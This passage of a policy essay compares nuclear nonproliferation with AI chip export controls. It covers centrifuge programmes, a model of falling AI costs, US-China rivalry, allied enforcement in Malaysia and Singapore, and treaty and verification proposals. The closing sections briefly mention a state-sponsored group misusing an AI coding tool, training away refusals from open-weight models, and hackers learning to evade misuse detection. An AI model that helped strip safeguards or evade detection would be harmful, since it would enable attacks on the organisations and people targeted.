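Kemp agrees that Khan's help was often a hindrance, but he draws the opposite lesson. Pakistan and Iran had centrifuge programmes before the help arrived, and he thinks they would almost certainly have succeeded alone. Pakistan's extra four years came at least partly from a poor design choice, so they are weak evidence for export controls.

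If an easy machine was within reach, why did these states buy a difficult one? Montgomery argues that they lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a shortcut. This is plausible, but a government that knows the history may not make the same mistake. Shutting down the smugglers could even push it to build its own centrifuges, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

### Why are there only nine nuclear states?

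Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test. That alone does not show that supply controls worked, because the states without weapons include both those that could not get a bomb and those that did not want one.

Kemp's list of 20 countries helps separate them. It includes all nine nuclear states and South Africa, which built a few bombs and later gave them up. The other ten acquired centrifuges in some form but never built a bomb. A lack of centrifuge technology can hardly explain why seven of those ten (Australia, Brazil, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden) never built one.

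Kemp thinks most capable states valued good relations with the rest of the world more than a bomb they had no urgent need for. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives much of the credit for this restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jenkins believes the treaty's members see a shared benefit in keeping it and do not want an arms race with their neighbours. Montgomery also names weak motives as a reason why Sweden, Australia and West Germany never went beyond exploring the idea of building a bomb.

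A fair test of supply controls would require states that wanted a bomb, kept trying and failed because they could not get the parts. Iraq and Libya come close to meeting this condition, but war ended Iraq's programme and Libya struggled to organise its own. Iran is the last of the ten.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran began its centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s and first enriched uranium in a cascade in 2006. It took about 20 years to do what the average programme in Kemp's study could do in a few. Its first production model, based on Khan's design, performed about as well as the German machine of 1959. Montgomery notes that Iran could not test a centrifuge with a new design until 2009.

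Controls probably account for some of that delay, but nobody can separate their effect from the effects of a poor design and weak management. Iran eventually learned to make centrifuges by the thousand. By then a shortage of parts was no longer the main obstacle, and diplomacy, sabotage, bombing and Iran's own hesitation probably mattered more.

North Korea has nuclear weapons even though it is poorer than Iran. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so centrifuge controls cannot have delayed it much. After getting sample centrifuges from Khan in about 2000, North Korea chose the better of his two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Before that, it had ordered aluminium tubes with telltale dimensions. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this clue better.

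North Korea needed roughly nine years to go from foreign samples to making its own parts, and export controls account for only some of that time. The case supports Kemp's view that a poor but determined state can master centrifuges, but it does not show that one could do so without any foreign help.

### Sytsma's model of falling costs

The RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, actors have a reason to acquire an AI capability when it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. Once a leading laboratory has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each fall in cost brings in actors who previously found the capability too expensive.

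The governments behind a control regime will tolerate some actors having the capability, but they have to stop others from getting it. Enforcement takes more work as the number of willing buyers grows, and it may eventually take more than the regime can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

Export controls and cloud access rules make AI capabilities more expensive to acquire, which mainly deters actors for whom they were only just worth the price. If the price doubles, a criminal group that would barely have broken even may give up, but a government that values the capability at ten times its original price will still want it.

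Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. To illustrate with invented numbers how policy can postpone failure, suppose a capability costs $90 million to reproduce, and only five actors, all trusted, would pay that much. Each year the cost falls by two-thirds, which triples the number of actors who would pay.

| Years from now | Cost | Actors who would pay | Actors to hold back |
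|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 million | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | $30 million | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | $10 million | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | $3.3 million | 135 | 130 |

If watching each untrusted actor costs $2 million a year and the enforcers have $100 million, they can watch 50. They run out of money after about 2.2 years. A control that made the capability ten times as expensive would postpone this to about 4.3 years. Halving the cost of watching each actor would let the enforcers watch 100 and gain them about seven months. In this example, a government can change its opponents' costs and its own monitoring costs, but it can do little about the threefold annual fall in the capability's cost.

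Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Tracking chips from the factory might qualify, because a few companies make nearly all the chips, however many people want to buy them. Investigating each suspicious customer separately would become much more expensive as the number of customers grew.

### How long is the delay?

If a control raises a buyer's cost, the buyer has to wait until the general fall in costs has cancelled the increase. Let *m* be the number of times by which the control multiplies the cost, and *f* the number of times by which the cost falls each year:

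delay in years = log *m* ÷ log *f*

If costs fall threefold a year, a control that doubles the cost buys log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A control that raises the cost tenfold buys about 2.1 years, only a little over three times as long.

| Effect of the control on cost | Costs fall 2-fold a year | Costs fall 3-fold a year | Costs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7 months | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
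| 2 times | 12 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |

A threefold fall is close to the best-known estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Cheaper chips would make the total cost fall faster. The data ended in 2023, and the pace may well have changed since.

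The effect of the chip controls on cost is harder to estimate. One reseller's alleged mark-up on smuggled chips suggests that the controls roughly doubled the price. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts hardware at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, so doubling its price would raise the total by 50 to 67 per cent. If the total cost falls threefold each year, that increase amounts to a delay of 4.4 to 5.6 months.

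This probably understates the delay for a large developer, because the formula covers only buyers who can get the chips they need by paying more. A laboratory that wants 100,000 chips in one building may be unable to get them from smugglers at any price.

The formula also applies only to a fixed capability. A rival trying to keep up with the leaders faces rising costs, because the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures in *Sovereign by necessity*. After two years at these rates, reproducing today's capability would cost a ninth as much, while a frontier run would cost about 12 times as much. Chip controls might therefore handicap China in a race for the best model long after they had stopped keeping an older but still dangerous capability from smaller buyers.

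### How far behind is China?

Chinese models were probably a few months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. Francis (2026) reported in Palladium magazine that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks. Moonshot released K3 about a week after Fable returned from suspension at the start of July. But Anthropic already had a model of the same class in limited use in April, which suggests a gap of around three months. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind.

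Benchmarks can make a model look better than it performs in ordinary use, and a laboratory may keep its strongest model to itself. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. If so, the gap is small partly because Moonshot can copy quickly, and it might widen if American companies got better at preventing the copying.

The gap does not show how much the chip controls have delayed Chinese laboratories, which might have been level without them or just as far behind for other reasons. Smuggled and rented American chips have also helped these laboratories, so a small gap could be the result of poor enforcement and would then be weak evidence of what strict controls would achieve.

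China's own chip production is better evidence that the controls still matter. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, so China may have received more AI chips from smugglers than from Huawei. Production has probably grown since then.

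Manufacturing equipment is one of the main limits. The most advanced chip factories use machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has never let it sell that type to China. Chinese factories have got further with older machines than many expected. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the US government had hoped to allow. But making such chips with older equipment takes more steps and tends to waste more chips.

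### Did the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitutes?

Supporters of the chip controls think the controls preserved an American lead. CNAS (2026) recommends using them to limit China's ability to develop and deploy frontier AI. Black-market prices support this view, since Chinese buyers probably wouldn't pay twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips if they could get enough good Chinese ones.

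Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won by itself. Chinese AI companies generally preferred Nvidia, but when Washington cut off the supply, they had a strong reason to buy Chinese chips and help improve them. Montgomery similarly asks whether continued exports of emerging technologies in general might make a buyer dependent and discourage it from inventing its own version. This view makes it easier to defend the American decision in January 2026 to consider selling China the H200.

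Controls can also hurt the companies that must obey them. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, calls the limits on ASML's sales to China necessary but warns that they put pressure on the revenue that funds research benefiting American AI hardware.

The critics' argument is weaker if the controls sped up China's effort to make its own chips rather than started it, and that seems more likely. Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the 2022 controls, and it later restricted imports of Nvidia's H20. A government that turns away American chips it could buy would probably have tried to make its own anyway.

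Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls could hold China back for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards, which is worthwhile only if the next few years matter most. For now, the evidence that Chinese companies are short of good chips is stronger than the evidence that they have domestic replacements. The black-market price should fall when this changes, because buyers will stop paying double once Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough. Licensed sales of the H200 would also lower the price, so analysts would have to account for them.

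A smaller buyer has fewer ways around the controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), which models the release of open-weight AI, finds that restriction keeps the gap between strong and weak actors wide when only the strong ones have substitutes. The same may be true of chips. China can pay its own manufacturers to catch up, but a sanctioned state like North Korea can't build an advanced chip industry. Its best hope is that older AI capabilities come to need so little computing power that they run on whatever chips it can get.

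### What should governments do with the time?

Sytsma proposes using the time gained to work on defences and on the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become widely available. A model that helped someone design a dangerous virus would not supply the DNA, the laboratory or the practical skill to grow it. Governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. Nuclear policy already takes much the same approach by concentrating on nuclear material.

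This works much less well against cyberattacks, which need few physical inputs beyond a computer and an internet connection. Governments would have to use the delay to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model, so defenders need access to such a model first. The American order of 12 June 2026 instead cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 along with everybody else's.

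Some attacks will succeed anyway. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) says damaging AI incidents may become persistent and wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. A hospital or an electricity company, for example, could practise working through computer failures.

Most of these measures take longer to put in place than the delays in the table. A 7.6-month delay is of little use to a government that starts drafting a DNA-screening law only when the control takes effect, because passing the law and training inspectors would probably take years. Even the delay from a tenfold rise in cost might be too short unless the work had already begun. The screening would also have to cover suppliers in other countries, since an attacker who fails a check in one country could order the same DNA from another.

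## Which states would have to cooperate?

The United States can write chip controls alone, but it needs other governments to make them work. The Dutch government decides what ASML may sell to China, Malaysian officers inspect shipments at Kuala Lumpur, and only the Chinese government can order a Chinese laboratory not to publish a model. American officials found it easier to get help stopping nuclear buyers, because nearly every government had already agreed that those buyers should not have nuclear weapons.

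### What did the nuclear bargain offer?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five members that tested a weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. About 190 states have joined, though many complain that the five have not kept that promise.

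The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. They were rivals on almost everything else, but both wanted few states to have nuclear weapons. China joined the treaty in 1992 and the NSG in 2004, long after a Chinese warhead design had reached A. Q. Khan. Some of this shared interest survives. In November 2026, President Trump told President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that both countries wanted Iran to have no nuclear weapon, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

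The bargain also spread some of the knowledge it was meant to control. Dodge and Hochberg point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that technology and trained staff from the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no inspectorate. The United States does offer a bargain of sorts, supplying chips to countries and companies that follow its rules. But the nuclear treaty gave America's main rival, the Soviet Union, the same status as America, whereas the chip controls bar China from buying the best chips. An AI treaty on the nuclear model would probably have to recognise China's right to advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with denying it those chips.

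### The states that make chips and chip-making machines

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan matter most after the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2023, under American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments began to require licences to export some advanced chip-making equipment, though both said their rules were not aimed at any one country. In December 2024 the United States imposed controls on 24 more types of equipment, with exemptions for allies, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

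Because there are so few suppliers, Washington has only a few governments to persuade. But each gives up a lot of trade and wants assurance that American companies will do the same. American policy has been erratic. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and reversed itself within months. In January 2026 it opened the way for China to buy the better H200, while members of Congress were trying to tighten the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these changes make it very hard for Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese partners to plan. A Dutch minister may also struggle to explain why ASML must refuse a Chinese order when Nvidia can accept one.

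The November 2026 rule probably did little to reassure them. The Commerce Department issued it just as Trump set off to meet Xi, and The Straits Times noted that he often makes technology threats before such meetings. He was due to see Xi again in Miami in mid-December. An ally could reasonably wait to see whether the rule survived that meeting before spending money to enforce it.

No ally has clearly relaxed its enforcement because of these reversals. Malaysia's two seizures and Taiwan's indictment of nine people came after the H200 decision. But those cases involved missing permits or allegedly forged documents, which governments have their own reasons to punish. Asking allies for new limits on lawful sales would test their patience more.

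The H200 decision has also produced few sales. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported that none of the chips had reached China, because Beijing restricted purchases. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai puts more of the blame on Washington, saying that US licence conditions have heightened Chinese fears of tampering and back doors.

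### Singapore and Malaysia

On the day the November rule came out, a Singapore government spokesperson responded that the country did not condone companies using their association with it "to circumvent or violate the laws of other countries", Ang reported. This is not a promise to enforce American law. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore would investigate firms that broke Singapore's own laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

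In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Super Micro about where servers were going. Lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. But a data centre operator that tells its supplier the truth and rents chips to a Chinese company without an American licence might break no Singaporean law.

Singapore has also had trouble getting information. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned in June that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore's investigators needed foreign records to check what the companies told them, so they asked the United States and other countries for help. Teo said Super Micro gave them very little. When asked why Washington was not cooperating, she said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. The two governments have since agreed to keep talking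 about the case. American officials were similarly reluctant to share evidence on the Khan network with Swiss prosecutors.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the new American rule two days after it came out. On 1 December he asked parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked US officials for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has also told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed or six related firms on the US trade blacklist.

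Giving Malaysian customs the list would be one of the easiest improvements Washington could make. Officers could then check each shipment leaving the country against the company that was supposed to be using the chips, though Nvidia might object to sharing its customers' names.

Malaysia's help has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but would refuse any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Five days later he wanted two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands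 of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

Anwar's reasons for cooperating are commercial. Malaysia has promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and has its own interest in its neighbours keeping the same promise. It has made no comparable commitment about China's computing power and does not seem to object to it. The United States is in effect offering investment and chips in exchange for Malaysia's cooperation, and China can offer investment too.

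### China's position

China rejects the American controls. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

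But Beijing does not object to AI export controls in principle. On 16 October 2026 it proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published that month, the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

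American negotiators could build on that aim. But the draft looks like a weak barrier to terrorists, since it exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

The United States would also need China's help against smaller states. North Korea does most of its trade with China, and American officials have almost no way to detect a few hundred restricted chips crossing the border between the two countries. Chinese customs officers could stop them, but would have little reason to enforce a rule aimed mainly at their own country.

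### Proposals for an AI treaty and inspectorate

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sets out the fullest plan on the nuclear model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would share research and benefits while checking that members regulate their frontier developers properly. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, first testing models together and later inspecting data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states certified by the agency to import the most advanced chips. It would start with a registry giving every chip a unique number, followed by random audits.

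Chatham House proposes something closer to a suppliers' group. The United States and its partners would coordinate limits on large training runs, cloud access and how people use finished models, because separate national rules leave gaps. China proposed a rival plan, a World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025.

| Nuclear model | Proposed AI counterpart | What members would gain | Main weakness |
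|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Access to the best chips | A state that makes good chips itself has less reason to join |
| IAEA | International AI Agency | Shared research and benefits | Inspections could expose secrets |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joint controls by the United States and its partners | Fewer gaps between national rules | Washington may change its own policy |

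Access to chips could be a strong incentive for Malaysia or Brazil to cooperate, but it would do less to attract China, which has been limiting its own purchases of the H200. Belfield accepts that the plan becomes much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training reduce the need for big clusters of chips. He also thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build, and chips could matter less by then.

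### Is AI too general to control?

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole approach is a "category error". Arms control counts weapons and caps them, they argue, but AI is a general industrial capability. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and help to design a protein that evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they read its proposed organisation as an attempt to slow down the leader. They would deny China and its partners chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools, and put pressure on allies to do the same. (A note in the article says that Claude largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument, with editing by the authors.)

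Their point about uses is persuasive, because an inspector looking at chips could not enforce a treaty that allowed legal briefs and banned phishing. The point is weaker against the narrower plans, which would count chips or large training runs and leave most uses alone. Their other claim is that inspectors cannot usefully check computing time, yet they want strict controls on cloud access and on chips already in circulation. Those controls would require finding out where the chips are and who is using them, so their policy needs some of the inspection they dismiss. The policy also depends on cooperation from allies and transit states, and Malaysia has already refused part of it.

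### Why proof of compliance gives away secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspectors might also be spies. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

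Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the same conflict over AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the problem depends on the technology. A missile silo is fairly easy to see from outside and has no civilian use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to look inside a working business.

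Daley places AI data centres somewhere in between. His test case is a US-China agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a set size before it starts. The building is easy to see, but to confirm the size of a run, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

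Better monitoring could make agreement harder. If a state fears what a rival's AI can infer from the data it releases, it will release less. The rival then has more doubts and asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear. Opponents at home can use the same doubts to demand a stricter standard of proof. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that how much doubt is acceptable depends on politicians as well as instruments.

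He recommends "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, in a way the inspected state can check. Existing methods have reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile government. He also wants joint technical tests before formal talks. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

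The argument is plausible, though untested for AI. Owners of centrifuge plants feared that nuclear inspectors would learn how the machines worked, so in 1983 a group of governments and the IAEA compromised on a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls each year. But those plants belonged mostly to friendly countries, and the IAEA has never had to inspect the American or Soviet weapons programmes. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide. Daley adds that the leader in a race has little reason to warn others of its progress if it expects to stay ahead.

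### Could they cooperate against terrorists anyway?

Cooperation against non-state groups requires much less, because neither government has to limit its own AI or admit inspectors. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. In it, Kyle Chan suggests that the two countries agree on what their models should refuse to do in areas such as biology and hacking, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up a hotline in case someone disguises an attack as the other country's work.

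The Chinese contributors broadly agree, with conditions. Zheng Lefeng argues that the nuclear system worked against terrorists because materials were tightly controlled, every government had to regulate its own companies, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He thinks tight control would fail for AI because the technology is cheap and widespread, so he wants an agreement on the most catastrophic uses instead of a broad denial of technology. Qi Haotian favours small practical steps that do not hold back poorer countries. The American scholar Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such measures will be enough while the great powers are using the same technology against each other.

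Recent events suggest that Washington and Beijing can agree on limited matters without settling the chip dispute. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, three days after the new chip rule, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement required inspections or major concessions, so they are modest evidence that the two governments could agree on harder subjects.

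Sharing information would be riskier. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. If American companies told Beijing how they detect misuse, government hackers could learn to avoid detection. The companies could more safely pass on the name of a suspected terrorist while keeping their methods secret, much as intelligence agencies do now.

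Models with published weights would be the hardest issue to agree on, because someone who has downloaded the weights can train away the model's refusals. The United States would probably want Chinese laboratories to withhold the weights of some of their most capable models. Those laboratories win customers by publishing weights, so China might ask for better chips in return. The two governments would then be bargaining over chip exports, the dispute they had tried to set aside.
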